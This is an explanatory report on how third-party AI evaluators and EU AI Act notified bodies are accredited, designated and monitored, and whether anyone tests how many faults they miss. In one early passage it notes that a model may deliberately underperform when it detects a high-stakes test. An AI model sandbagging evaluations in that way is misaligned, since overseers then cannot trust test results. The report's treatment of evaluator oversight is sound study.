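# Accreditation and performance testing of third-party AI evaluators: EU notified bodies, frontier audit proposals and safety institutes

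## What is the difference between accrediting an evaluator and testing its work?

An AI evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests an AI model or system, or audits the company behind it. An evaluator that judges a developer's claims or practices against a standard is an auditor. The field is young. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and count a review by METR, a non-profit research group, of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from its models among the first audits to reach even the lowest level. Other industries have used outside checkers for much longer, such as laboratories that test food and accountants who audit company books. Showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements is called conformity assessment.

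Accreditation is the usual way to decide which evaluators to trust. An independent body examines an evaluator and formally finds it competent for a stated activity. Testing the evaluator's work is a separate exercise in which someone repeats a job the evaluator has done, or gives it cases with known answers, and counts the errors. An evaluator can stay accredited for years without being tested this way.

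### Why a clean report is hard to interpret

When an evaluator finds no dangerous behaviour in a model, the report reads the same whether the model has none or the evaluator missed it. Medical testing has the same problem. In *Novel methodology to assess sputum smear microscopy quality in private laboratories*, researchers sent each of seven laboratories seven prepared specimens, six with tuberculosis bacteria and one without. Three laboratories called every specimen negative. They were right about the specimen without bacteria, and a patient who saw only that result would have had no reason to doubt it.

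How much a clean report reduces the chance of a fault depends on the share of faults the evaluator catches. In a hypothetical example, 30 of 100 AI models have a serious fault, and no evaluator ever raises a false alarm. An evaluator that catches 90% of faults will issue 73 clean reports, of which 3 are wrong. One that catches 20% will issue 94, of which 24 are wrong. A clean report therefore cuts the chance of a fault from 30% to about 4% if it comes from the first evaluator, but only to about 26% if it comes from the second. Readers need to know the evaluator's catch rate to interpret a clean report, and ordinary evaluation reports do not include it.

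Brundage and colleagues' account of practice at the end of 2025 suggests that an expert reader could seldom judge an evaluator's work from its methods. Most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. The documents that developers publish alongside a model often left out the evaluator's methods and sometimes its name, and the contracts were confidential. Developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Even a full account of the methods would leave some doubt, because a model may have trained on the test questions or may deliberately underperform when it can detect what is at stake in a test.

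An evaluator can also benefit financially from missing a fault. If the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, an unwelcome finding puts the next contract at risk and, in AI, may also jeopardize access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues want fees that do not depend on the result, but they consider this insufficient because of these risks.

The clearest measurement of the problem comes from air and water pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid their own auditors. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) sent independent technicians to repeat the readings and found that 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The audit teams had to meet technical standards, and the regulator recertified them every two years. Lack of skill was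 not the main cause, because the same audit firms reported more truthfully at plants where the researchers had changed who chose, paid and checked them. The researchers warn that their findings may not apply in other sectors, and AI evaluators may well behave better, since many are non-profits with a reputation to protect. But the Gujarat auditors had passed the kind of check that accreditation relies on, and many of their reports were still false.

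### The chain of trust

The developer makes a claim about its model, and the evaluator checks it. Outsiders cannot easily judge the evaluator, so an accreditation body or a public authority judges it for them. Someone has to check that body too.

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) sets out one version of this chain. Each member state appoints a single national accreditation body (Germany's is called DAkkS), which must be non-profit and may neither sell evaluation services nor own a share in an evaluator. It must monitor the evaluators it has accredited and restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate of any that is no longer competent. The member state monitors the accreditation body, and so do accreditation bodies from other countries, through a peer evaluation whose outcome is public. The European Commission and the member states oversee the peer evaluation system.

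A worldwide arrangement operates above the European one and also relies on peer evaluation. A single organisation has run it since January 2026, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). Accreditation bodies have no final independent judge; they declare their own compliance with the international standard for their work, and peer assessment adds confidence to that declaration, as Carnahan and Phelps explain in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (2018).

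Under the EU regulation, peers look mostly at organisation: independence, staffing, confidentiality and internal controls. The regulation also requires an accreditation body to verify that evaluators carry out their assessments "in an appropriate manner", but it explains this phrase as meaning that they avoid placing unnecessary burdens on companies. Every organisation in the chain can therefore meet its requirements without anyone knowing how many faults the evaluator misses.

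The relationship between developer and evaluator draws the most criticism. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at DAkkS, report in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars object to letting private bodies assess high-risk AI while under contract to the companies they assess. Oversight of auditors is still largely a proposal for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

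### Accreditation, designation, licensing and certification

People use these four words loosely, and a laboratory that tests meat for bacteria is a good case for separating them.

A national accreditation body accredits a laboratory after assessing it against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and finding it competent to use particular methods. According to IAF's *What is certification*, accreditation is voluntary in most countries.

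A government designates an evaluator by authorising it to do a task, such as analysing the samples that a food authority's inspectors collect. The Saudi food and drug authority's *Regulations for Designation of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2024) distinguishes this from accreditation, which attests to an evaluator's competence. Designation often requires accreditation. Under the chapter *Sampling, analyses, tests and diagnoses* (2023) of the EU's rules on food controls, an authority may designate only a laboratory that is accredited, has enough trained staff and is free of conflicts of interest. When an EU member state designates an evaluator under a product law and notifies the Commission, the evaluator becomes a notified body.

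A licence is permission to do the work at all. A laboratory without designation can still test meat for private customers, but one without a legally required licence has to close. Under a 1967 Act, the United States licensed clinical laboratories that worked across state lines. Licensees had to take part in a testing programme that used prepared samples, according to an early NIST report on such laboratories.

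An evaluator receives accreditation and usually gives certification, which is an independent statement that a product, a person or a management system meets requirements. An example is a certificate for the food-safety system of a sausage factory. Common usage blurs this distinction, and both the Gujarat auditors and American medical laboratories are called "certified".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a large accreditation programme for laboratories. NIST's *Accreditation* describes accreditation as "solely a finding of laboratory competence" and disclaims any guarantee of a laboratory's performance or data. But the same programme requires laboratories to analyse test samples before it accredits them, so accreditation can include a test of results, depending on the scheme. Laboratories can also be tested without being accredited. EU food law lets authorities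 designate unaccredited laboratories that only look for the parasite *Trichinella* in meat, provided that they work under supervision and regularly do well in comparative tests.

### Seven ways to check an evaluator

The checks below run from the weakest to the strongest evidence about an evaluator's results.

1. Document review: an assessor reads the evaluator's procedures, staff qualifications, contracts and conflict-of-interest rules. A missing procedure will show up, and so may an owner with shares in a client. The assessor learns what the evaluator means to do, but not whether it does it.

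2. On-site assessment: the assessor visits, interviews staff and inspects equipment and records. Gaps between the manual and daily practice come to light here, and NIST's programme requires laboratories to resolve them before accreditation. A tidy, well-run laboratory may still use a method that misses the fault.

3. Witnessed assessment: the assessor watches the evaluator do a real job. Poor judgement and skipped steps become visible, at least those that staff do not correct because someone is watching. Since nobody knows the true state of the product, the assessor cannot tell whether the evaluator has missed anything.

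4. Review of finished files: the assessor picks completed jobs and asks whether the evidence in each file supports its conclusion. The evaluator did that work without an observer, which is an advantage over witnessing. But a fault that nobody looked for leaves no trace in the file, and an invented reading looks much like a real one.

5. Re-performance: a second evaluator repeats the work with the same access, to see whether the conclusion holds. In Gujarat the technicians returned unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. This catches carelessness and invention. It will not catch a fault that both evaluators miss because they share a method, and with AI the developer may have changed the model in the meantime.

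6. Announced proficiency testing: an organiser gives evaluators cases whose right answer is known, or agreed among the participants, and scores their results. It is the first check on the list that yields a rate of missed faults. Under the US rules for clinical laboratories, known as CLIA, it is the only external measure of performance that the law requires, according to MLO's *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing*. The weakness is that participants know about the test and can take special care. The forensic scientists behind *Blind testing in firearms* add that such tests do not resemble routine casework in their packaging and paperwork, and that other scholars have found them too easy.

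7. Blind proficiency testing: the organiser disguises the test case as ordinary work. The score then reflects what the evaluator does on a normal day. When Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, sent certified laboratories the same blood samples both openly and in disguise, unacceptable results rose from 4.5% to 17.7%, though they judged most of the differences clinically insignificant. A blind case also exercises everything around the analysis, from the intake of evidence to the final report. This is one reason the Houston Forensic Science Center runs blind cases on top of the yearly tests that its accreditation demands, as Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe.

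The order ranks the checks only by the evidence they give about results. A document review might quickly reveal that an evaluator's director used to work for the client, which a blind test would not. The stronger checks are also harder to arrange. Re-performance requires the developer to give access twice. Proficiency testing requires cases with a settled answer. In AI, such a case can be a model organism, which is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known fault. To make the test blind, somebody would have to give the evaluator that model as if it were a genuine product, presumably with the developer's help. Both forms of proficiency testing measure only the faults that the organiser thought to include. If the organiser treats the most common answer as correct, an error that all participants share will go undetected.

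Performance testing is ongoing if it is repeated after the evaluator is approved and failure has consequences, such as suspension. Gujarat's rules allowed the regulator to strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, but Duflo and colleagues found that the auditors' work received very little scrutiny, so they were unlikely to be struck off. A yearly test meets only the first condition if failing it has no consequences. Recertifying a team's diplomas every two years is ongoing, but it doesn't test performance. The EU's accreditation regulation requires both monitoring and sanctions but doesn't specify which of the seven checks the monitoring should use.

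Every regime described below is assessed against these seven checks and this meaning of "ongoing". The regimes cover three groups of evaluators. Notified bodies are organisations that EU member states designate to carry out conformity assessments, here under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Private frontier auditors are companies and non-profits that examine the developers of the most capable models, usually under contract with those developers. Safety institutes are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that test advanced models and develop testing methods.

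## Which AI systems need a notified body in the EU, and how does an organisation become one?

Most AI systems sold in the EU do not need a notified body. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires a conformity assessment only for systems it classifies as high-risk. For most of those, the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) does the assessment itself. Notified bodies are involved mainly in biometrics and in products such as medical devices and lifts, for which EU law already required outside checks. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, rewriting the rules for products and postponing the dates when the high-risk requirements start to apply.

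### Which systems need an outside assessment

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, and Annex I lists the laws that cover the products.

The first item in Annex III, biometrics, covers remote identification of people, sorting people by sensitive traits, and emotion recognition. It does not cover software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be, such as a phone's face unlock. The assessment procedure for the biometric systems it covers depends on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Jacobs and colleagues explain that a provider that has fully applied these standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, may either assess itself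 under Annex VI or go to a notified body under Annex VII. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only some of them, it must go to a notified body.

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management. If the high-risk rules applied today, biometric providers would therefore have to use a notified body. Once the remaining standards are published, a provider that follows all of them can assess itself, so mandatory outside assessment of biometrics may be temporary.

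A public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body when a biometric system meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs an Annex VII assessment.

The rest of Annex III covers critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Providers of these systems assess their own compliance, whether or not standards exist. For example, a company selling software that ranks job applicants checks its own quality management and technical documentation, then signs a declaration. The Commission can extend Annex VII to these uses, but must first consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

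For products, the test is whether the AI is the product itself or a safety component of it, and whether the relevant product law requires an outside assessment. Section A of Annex I now lists eleven product laws, covering toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics. The provider follows the procedure in the product law, with the AI Act's requirements added to it.

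The European Parliament and Council narrowed this category. AI used only for convenience, performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A product that needs an outside check only because of a risk such as radio interference no longer qualifies either. They also moved machinery to Section B, alongside vehicles and aircraft, where the AI Act's requirements apply only through the sector's own law. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. A machinery notified body may therefore still examine a robot's safety software, but under the machinery law.

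A high-risk product does not always need a notified body. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it has applied harmonised standards. The amended Article 43 keeps this option only if the manufacturer has also applied standards, or the Commission's specifications, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

| What is on the market | Who assesses it | Relevant rules apply from |
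|---|---|---|
| Biometric system, standards fully applied | Provider or notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, standards missing or partly applied | Notified body (a public authority for police, immigration and asylum systems) | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III use, such as hiring or credit scoring | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in a product under Annex I, Section A | Notified body, unless the product law allows self-assessment with standards | 2 August 2028 |
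| General-purpose AI model as such | No conformity assessment | 2 August 2025 |

A frontier model on its own does not need a notified body. The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from AI systems, and the Commission's AI Office supervises their developers under a different set of duties. A notified body becomes involved when someone uses the model to build a system of the kinds described above, such as a tool that reads customers' emotions from their voices. The notified body assesses that system for its intended purpose and does not test whether the underlying model could help someone write malware.

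A high-risk system that is on the market before the date that applies to it has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The recitals extend this to later units of the same type and model, which the provider can go on selling without new certification. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Some providers may therefore hurry to launch before the deadline, and demand for notified bodies could grow more slowly than the two dates suggest.

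### What a notified body does under Annex VII

Annex VII combines an audit of the company with an examination of the system. It works as follows.

1. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice. It hands over its quality management documents and a list of the AI systems they cover, and declares that it has not made the same application elsewhere.

2. The body assesses the quality management system, meaning the provider's written rules and routines for designing, testing and monitoring its AI. These have to cover data management, risk management, the reporting of serious incidents and the monitoring of systems after sale. The body gives a reasoned decision.

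3. The body examines the technical documentation of the particular system, including its design, its training data and its test results. Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if necessary by remote connection. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for the documentation, which notified bodies have to accept, and the 2026 amendments extended this option to somewhat larger companies.

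4. If the file leaves doubts, the body can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the body, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

5. The body can obtain access to the trained model, including its parameters, only as a last resort. Access must be necessary to judge conformity, all other reasonable means must have proved insufficient, and the body must give reasons for its request. The law on trade secrets and intellectual property continues to apply.

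6. The body issues a certificate or refuses one with reasons. For an Annex III system the certificate lasts at most four years, and for a product at most five. If the training data caused the refusal, the provider must retrain the system before it applies again.

7. After certification the body audits the provider periodically and may visit the premises where development takes place. It can also run further tests on the certified system. The provider must report planned changes, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

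The procedure gives a notified body considerably more access than an ordinary user has. At the end of 2025, most frontier evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. But the body can use its strongest powers only after it becomes dissatisfied with the provider's evidence. If it finds the provider's own tests convincing, it can issue a certificate without running any tests itself. If those tests missed a fault and the documentation looks sound, the later steps do not require the body to look for the fault.

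Access is also harder to arrange when the provider builds its system on another company's model, because the provider may not hold the model's parameters. The amended Article 25 requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. That contract may then affect how much a notified body can see.

### AI in products: the criticism and the legislators' answer

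Most procedures in EU product law are built from eight standard modules, lettered A to H. In Module B, a notified body examines the design of a product type, and in Module C the manufacturer ensures that production matches it. Module H focuses on the manufacturer's quality system. Jacobs and colleagues mapped these modules onto the AI Act and found that many products can reach the market by a procedure very different from Annex VII. Modules B, C, F and G do not require an audit or continued surveillance of the quality management system.

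Jacobs and colleagues consider this a serious defect for AI, because a system that goes on learning can get worse after the examination, and an opaque system's behaviour is hard to predict from a single inspection. For example, a system's outputs may influence the data it later learns from, making it steadily more biased. An examiner who saw only the finished product might find nothing wrong. They conclude that the notified body also has to check how the company notices and handles such changes, and keep checking while the system is in use.

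Under the original Article 43(3), product assessments had to follow Annex VII's rules on documentation, tests and model access, but did not have to include its audit of quality management. Under a combination such as Modules B and C, nobody had to audit the organisation behind the AI. The Commission proposed to add the audit and, in the same amendment, to delete the rules on documentation and tests. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this would create the opposite gap. Under Module H, a notified body could then have approved a company's procedures without examining the AI system.

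As adopted, the amended Article 43(3) requires a product assessment to cover the quality management system and apply Annex VII's points on data access, further tests, model access, retraining and surveillance. Jacobs and colleagues' article came out on 17 July 2026, nine days after the regulation was signed, but it discusses the Commission's proposal, so their objection to the procedures concerns a version that never became law. On paper, the European Parliament and Council have closed this gap wherever a notified body assesses the product.

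Their objection to the classification still stands. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product law requires an outside assessment, and the drafters of most product laws did not have AI in mind. For example, custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, even when their class would normally require one, unless they are implantable devices in the highest risk class. Custom-made software that informs a diagnosis can therefore fall outside the high-risk rules even if its mistakes could kill a patient. Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators probably did not intend this and call for an urgent correction, which the 2026 amendments do not include.

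The argument for reusing the product procedures is that manufacturers should not have to go through two separate assessments of the same device. Jacobs and colleagues object that the classification ignores how adding AI can itself make a product riskier. They do accept that the link to product risk looks rational at first sight, because AI that guards against injury deserves more scrutiny than AI that does not. Some sector laws partly compensate for the omission. The machinery law, for example, requires an outside body to assess certain self-evolving safety components.

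A Commission decision due by 2 August 2027 could reopen the argument about procedures. The Commission must specify where product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that the corresponding AI requirements can be limited. The regulation forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection, but if the Commission interprets equivalence broadly, notified bodies would have fewer AI-specific requirements to check.

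### When the AI Office is responsible

Under the amended Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group made both the system and the model. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The rule for systems built on a company's own model has exceptions, including Annex I products, critical infrastructure, and certain systems for law enforcement, border control, finance and the courts.

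If one of these systems is high-risk and needs an outside assessment, Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for that assessment before the system goes on sale. In practice this should mostly concern biometrics. A typical case would be a developer selling an emotion-recognition tool based on its own frontier model. The provider applies to the Commission, which must entrust the assessment to a notified body designated under the Act. The body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the assessment from it immediately if it performs inadequately.

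This weakens the ordinary commercial relationship, in which the provider picks its own assessor, but does not remove it, because the provider still pays the notified body directly. In Gujarat, researchers changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. Article 75(1e) appears to change only who chooses the assessor, and it sets no method for choosing among bodies. It also gives the Commission a sanction for inadequate work, but does not require anyone to repeat the body's tests.

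### How an organisation becomes a notified body

Every member state must have at least one notifying authority to assess, designate and monitor notified bodies. Member states may leave the assessment and monitoring to their national accreditation body. The notifying authority may not sell assessments or consultancy, and the officials who decide on a designation must be different from those who assessed the applicant.

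An organisation applies to the relevant authority in the country where it is established. Its application describes the assessments it wants to perform and the types of AI system for which it claims competence, and includes an accreditation certificate if it has one. Accreditation is not compulsory. Under Article 29, as reproduced on the legal website Springlex, an applicant without a certificate can instead supply all the documentary evidence the authority needs to verify its competence and monitor it regularly.

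The AI Act does not name a standard for accrediting bodies that carry out Annex VII assessments. European co-operation for Accreditation, the network of national accreditation bodies, prefers EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the network chose it because under Annex VII the body both audits quality management and assesses technical documentation, and the second task belongs to product certification.

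Each of the main alternative standards covers only part of the competence needed. EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for bodies that audit management systems, so accreditation under it does not by itself show that a body can assess a technical product. EN ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies and does not establish competence to assess quality management. The network prefers 17021-1 for some product procedures that rely on full quality assurance, but then requires additional product knowledge. The network's preferences have no legal force, but Jacobs and colleagues judge them well suited to AI. They criticise the product procedures, but not the standards for the bodies that carry them out.

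With or without accreditation, the applicant has to meet the requirements of Article 31:

- It must be independent of the provider it assesses, of that provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither its management nor its assessors may help to design, market or use such systems, and it may not offer consultancy that would compromise its judgement.
- It must always have enough technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI, the handling of data and the Act's requirements. If it uses outside experts, it needs enough expertise of its own to evaluate their work.
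- It needs procedures for impartiality and confidentiality, suitable cybersecurity, and usually liability insurance. It must also keep up with the relevant standards and take part in coordination among notified bodies.

These requirements all concern the organisation and its people. Article 31 does not require an applicant to pass a test by finding a known fault in a system, and it sets no acceptable rate of missed faults. An authority could demand such a test as evidence of competence, but it can also designate a body without one. Of the seven checks, document review and on-site assessment suit the written requirements.

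Each designation covers only certain kinds of AI, identified by codes in the new Annex XIV. One group of codes refers to the eleven product laws and another to the three kinds of biometric system. A third group describes the technology, with codes for rule-based expert systems, for machine learning on structured data, sound, text or images, for systems that learn from their environment, and for generative AI. These technology codes can be combined with codes from the other two groups. A body that wants to assess software for reading X-rays would presumably apply for both AIP 0111 (medical devices) and AIH 0204 (systems that process images and video).

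Generative systems, including those based on general-purpose models, have the code AIH 0301. Agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, comes under AIH 0401, a residual code for emerging technologies that no other code covers. Most current agents run on general-purpose models, so they seem to fit the generative code as well. If authorities interpret the codes differently, a body designated to assess agents in one country might lack the right code in another. The Commission can amend the list as the technology changes.

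Once satisfied, the notifying authority notifies the Commission and the other member states through an electronic system. They have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other documents. The body may start work only if nobody objects in that time. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the country and the body concerned and decides whether the authorisation is justified. The European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to give each notified body an identification number and publish a list of the bodies and the activities they may perform. Designation has no fixed term, and the notifying authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw it.

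### The shorter route for existing product bodies

Many candidates are already notified bodies under a product law, and the European Parliament and Council have made designation easier for them. Where the product law provides for it, a body can submit a single application and undergo one assessment for both that law and the AI Act. The authority responsible for the product law handles the application unless the member state names another. A body that works under several product laws applies only once for the AI Act, and its designation covers all of them. It can also reuse documents and certificates from earlier designations.

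Bodies already notified under a product law may assess the AI in the products they cover before they are designated under the AI Act, but only if their compliance with four of the Article 31 requirements was checked during that earlier notification. The four are independence from providers, freedom from conflicting activities, professional competence, and sufficient expert staff. These bodies must apply for a full designation by 28 January 2028.

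It is unclear whether a body that applies on time keeps its interim power if it is still waiting for an answer after that date. Article 43 sets a deadline for the application but does not state that the power then ends. But a recital describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so only until late January 2028. The high-risk rules for products begin about six months later. If the recital is followed, a body with a pending application would lose its authority just as manufacturers were trying to finish their assessments.

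### Where things stood late in 2026

Member states should have named their notifying authorities by 2 August 2025, but most did not. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act's implementation, found in June 2026 that nine of the 27 had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve had draft laws or announcements, or had designated only one of the two. The other six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had designated neither.

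*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) recorded 28 notifying authorities across 30 European countries on 1 September. This later count is a poor guide to how many countries are ready to receive applications, because several have more than one authority. Finland and Ireland have four each and Slovenia has five. By the Future of Life Institute's list, the nine countries above have 19 between them.

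Since June, Germany's upper house has cleared the national implementing law, according to *KI-MIG*, a statement from the TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies. The government's draft made the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) the notifying authority, a role it already has for radio equipment. According to *Notification*, a page on the agency's website from before the law, Germany intended to keep using the existing authorities for each product sector unless the legislature decided otherwise.

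The first accreditations came before many of these arrangements were in place. On 10 March 2026 the testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it for all three kinds of biometric system, and called itself the first body accredited under the Act. Two weeks later BSI (2026), a British standards and certification company, announced that the same council had accredited it for all three as well. BSI described its accreditation as temporary.

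Neither company mentioned notification. DEKRA did say that it was now authorised to conduct conformity assessments, but accreditation alone does not give a body that right under the AI Act. The body must also be designated, which was difficult in the Netherlands because the law that would name the notifying authorities was still a draft in June, with ten sectoral authorities sharing the role. The announcements therefore show that two bodies are accredited, but do not show that either is notified. Only the Commission's public list can confirm how many organisations may now issue certificates under the Act, and a provider should check that its assessor is listed there before signing a contract.

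Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, doubts that there will be enough capacity in time. In a statement written before the amendments became law, it complained that legislators had let almost two years pass largely unused. It expected that designation procedures might begin in early 2027, leaving less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices, and said that missing standards would complicate each assessment. It predicted differing national practices, bottlenecks towards the deadline and a failed implementation for medical devices.

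Team-NB's members have an interest in a longer transition, but the delays they describe are real. The amending regulation cites late standards and the slow creation of national frameworks as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. It also addresses some of Team-NB's concerns. Existing bodies can work under the interim power, those under the medical-device laws should be able to use the single application, and a recital confirms that bodies can apply at any time. The Commission also plans guidelines on designation and on the competences that bodies need, according to a document on IPEX, a website where the EU's parliaments share information. These measures don't help an applicant whose country has no authority to receive the application.

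The shortage may affect biometrics first. The rules for biometric systems start on 2 December 2027, eight months before those for products, and the interim power covers only bodies that already work under a product law. If the missing standards are not ready by then, providers of new biometric systems will need a body with a full AI Act designation, except where a public authority does the assessment. The Commission will also need such a body for any biometric system that the AI Office is responsible for.

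## Who checks notified bodies after designation, and does anyone test their judgement?

Designation under the AI Act has no fixed term, so an organisation that a country designates in 2027 could still be certifying AI systems in 2040 without having reapplied. The notifying authority must monitor it, the European Commission may investigate it, and a national accreditation body will reassess it if it holds an accreditation certificate. They look at how the organisation is structured and how it works, but none of them has to find out how many faults it misses.

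| Control in the AI Act | What triggers it | What it looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by the notifying authority (Article 28) | Nothing; the duty is permanent | Whatever the authority chooses |
| Updating of documents (Article 29(4)) | A relevant change at the notified body | Documents |
| Rules on subcontracting (Article 33) | The body passes work to another organisation | Documents about the subcontractor and its work |
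| Reporting duties (Article 45) | A decision on a certificate, or a request | Decisions, but not whether they were right |
| Investigation by the notifying authority (Article 36) | Sufficient reason to think the body is falling short | Compliance and conduct, then past certificates |
| Investigation by the Commission (Article 37) | Reasons to doubt competence or compliance | Competence and conduct |
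| Coordination group (Article 38) | Nothing; the group is permanent | Shared practice |

### What the notifying authority gets to see

The European Commission's text of *Article 28* requires the notifying authorities of all member states to develop their monitoring procedures together. Each authority must have enough competent staff, with expertise where applicable in information technology, AI and law. The article doesn't specify how often or by what method authorities must check notified bodies, so one country could visit them every year and sample their files, while another mostly reads what they send in.

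Monitoring checks a body against the requirements for designation, which mainly concern independence, staff and procedures. One relates more directly to results, since the European Commission's text of *Article 31* requires a body's structure and operation to ensure confidence in its performance and in the results of its assessments. An authority could cite this when asking for evidence about results. But the requirement is about responsibilities and reporting lines, and a body can have those in good order and still overlook faults.

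Much of the authority's information comes from the body itself, which must update the documents from its application whenever relevant changes occur. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept this duty when it amended Article 29(4). The authority should presumably hear about it if the head of biometric testing resigns, but no update is required if the assessors have overlooked the same flaw for two years, because nothing has changed.

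*Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires the body to report the certificates and approvals it has issued, refused, restricted, suspended or withdrawn. An authority could work out each body's refusal rate from these reports, but couldn't tell from them whether a low rate meant lenient assessors or well-prepared clients. The body must also pass on any request from a market surveillance authority for information about its assessments, which may be the first sign that a certified system has gone wrong.

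Article 34 requires a notified body to give the authority all relevant documentation on request, including the provider's. An authority with good technical staff could pick ten finished files and judge whether the evidence supports the certificates, but the Act does not require this.

The laboratory that tests an AI system may be a subcontractor of the notified body. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 33 Subsidiaries of Notified Bodies and Subcontracting* sets out the conditions for subcontracting. The provider must agree, and the notified body must ensure that the subcontractor meets the requirements of Article 31, inform the authority and take full responsibility for the work. It must also keep documents on the subcontractor's qualifications and work available to the authority for five years after the subcontracting ends. Article 33 requires it to publish a list of its subsidiaries but not of its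 outside subcontractors, so a buyer may never learn which laboratory ran the tests behind a certificate.

Two notified bodies will rarely assess the same system at the same time, so the authority doesn't get two independent judgements to compare, and disagreements between bodies stay hidden. This is a side effect of two sensible precautions. A provider applying under Annex VII declares that it has not made the same application to another body, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor. Notified bodies must also tell one another about the approvals and certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn.

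### Suspension, withdrawal and what happens to certificates

The notifying authority must investigate without delay if it has sufficient reason to believe that a body no longer meets Article 31 or is failing in its obligations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36* page does not define "sufficient reason". A complaint, an accident involving a certified system or a poor file would presumably count, as would a bad test score if the authority had one. The body may respond to the objections. If the authority then confirms the failure, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on its seriousness.

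Suppose a company sells a tool that reads customers' emotions from their voices, and its notified body loses its designation on 1 March 2029. The body has ten days to tell the company. The notifying authority has about three months to report on how the withdrawal affects the body's certificates, and must make the body suspend or withdraw any that it issued unduly. If the company's certificate is not among them, it can remain valid for nine months, until 1 December 2029, on two conditions. The authorities in the company's country must first confirm that the system poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body must take immediate responsibility for the system and complete its assessment by 1 March 2030. Since the assessment deadline is later than 1 December, the national authority can extend the certificate in three-month steps, up to 12 months in total.

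When a notified body is suspended or restricted, its certificates can stay valid if the notifying authority confirms within a month that they involve no risk and sets out a timeline for fixing the problem. They can also stay valid if the authority confirms that the body will issue no relevant certificates in the meantime and states whether the body can still oversee the existing ones. If the body cannot, the provider has three months to show that another notified body has temporarily taken over.

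To decide which certificates a body issued unduly, the authority has to review the body's past judgements. This is the closest these articles come to examining results, and it happens only after a problem with the body has been found. Under the Act, the authority can choose whether to reread the files or have the systems tested again.

The transfer of certificates also incidentally provides a second opinion, because when a body closes or loses its designation, its successor has to assess systems that the first body had already approved. If the successor rejected six of forty inherited systems, the authority would have some evidence about the first body's work, although the systems might have changed since. The Act does not require anyone to compare the two bodies' decisions, and by then it would be too late to correct the first body.

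### The Commission and the other notified bodies

A national authority may be slow to act against a notified body in its own country, perhaps because the body is a large employer or the only one available. The European Commission's text of *Article 37* provides a remedy. The Commission must, where necessary, investigate all cases in which there are reasons to doubt a body's competence or its continued compliance. If it finds that the body falls short, it asks the member state to take corrective measures. If the member state fails to do so, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself, after consulting a committee of national representatives. (It can also withdraw an assessment that it has delegated for a system under the AI Office.)

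The article mentions competence but does not say how the Commission should determine whether a body is competent. It provides for only one source of information, the notifying authority, which must supply everything relevant on request. If the authority has never tested the body, it will have no test results to supply.

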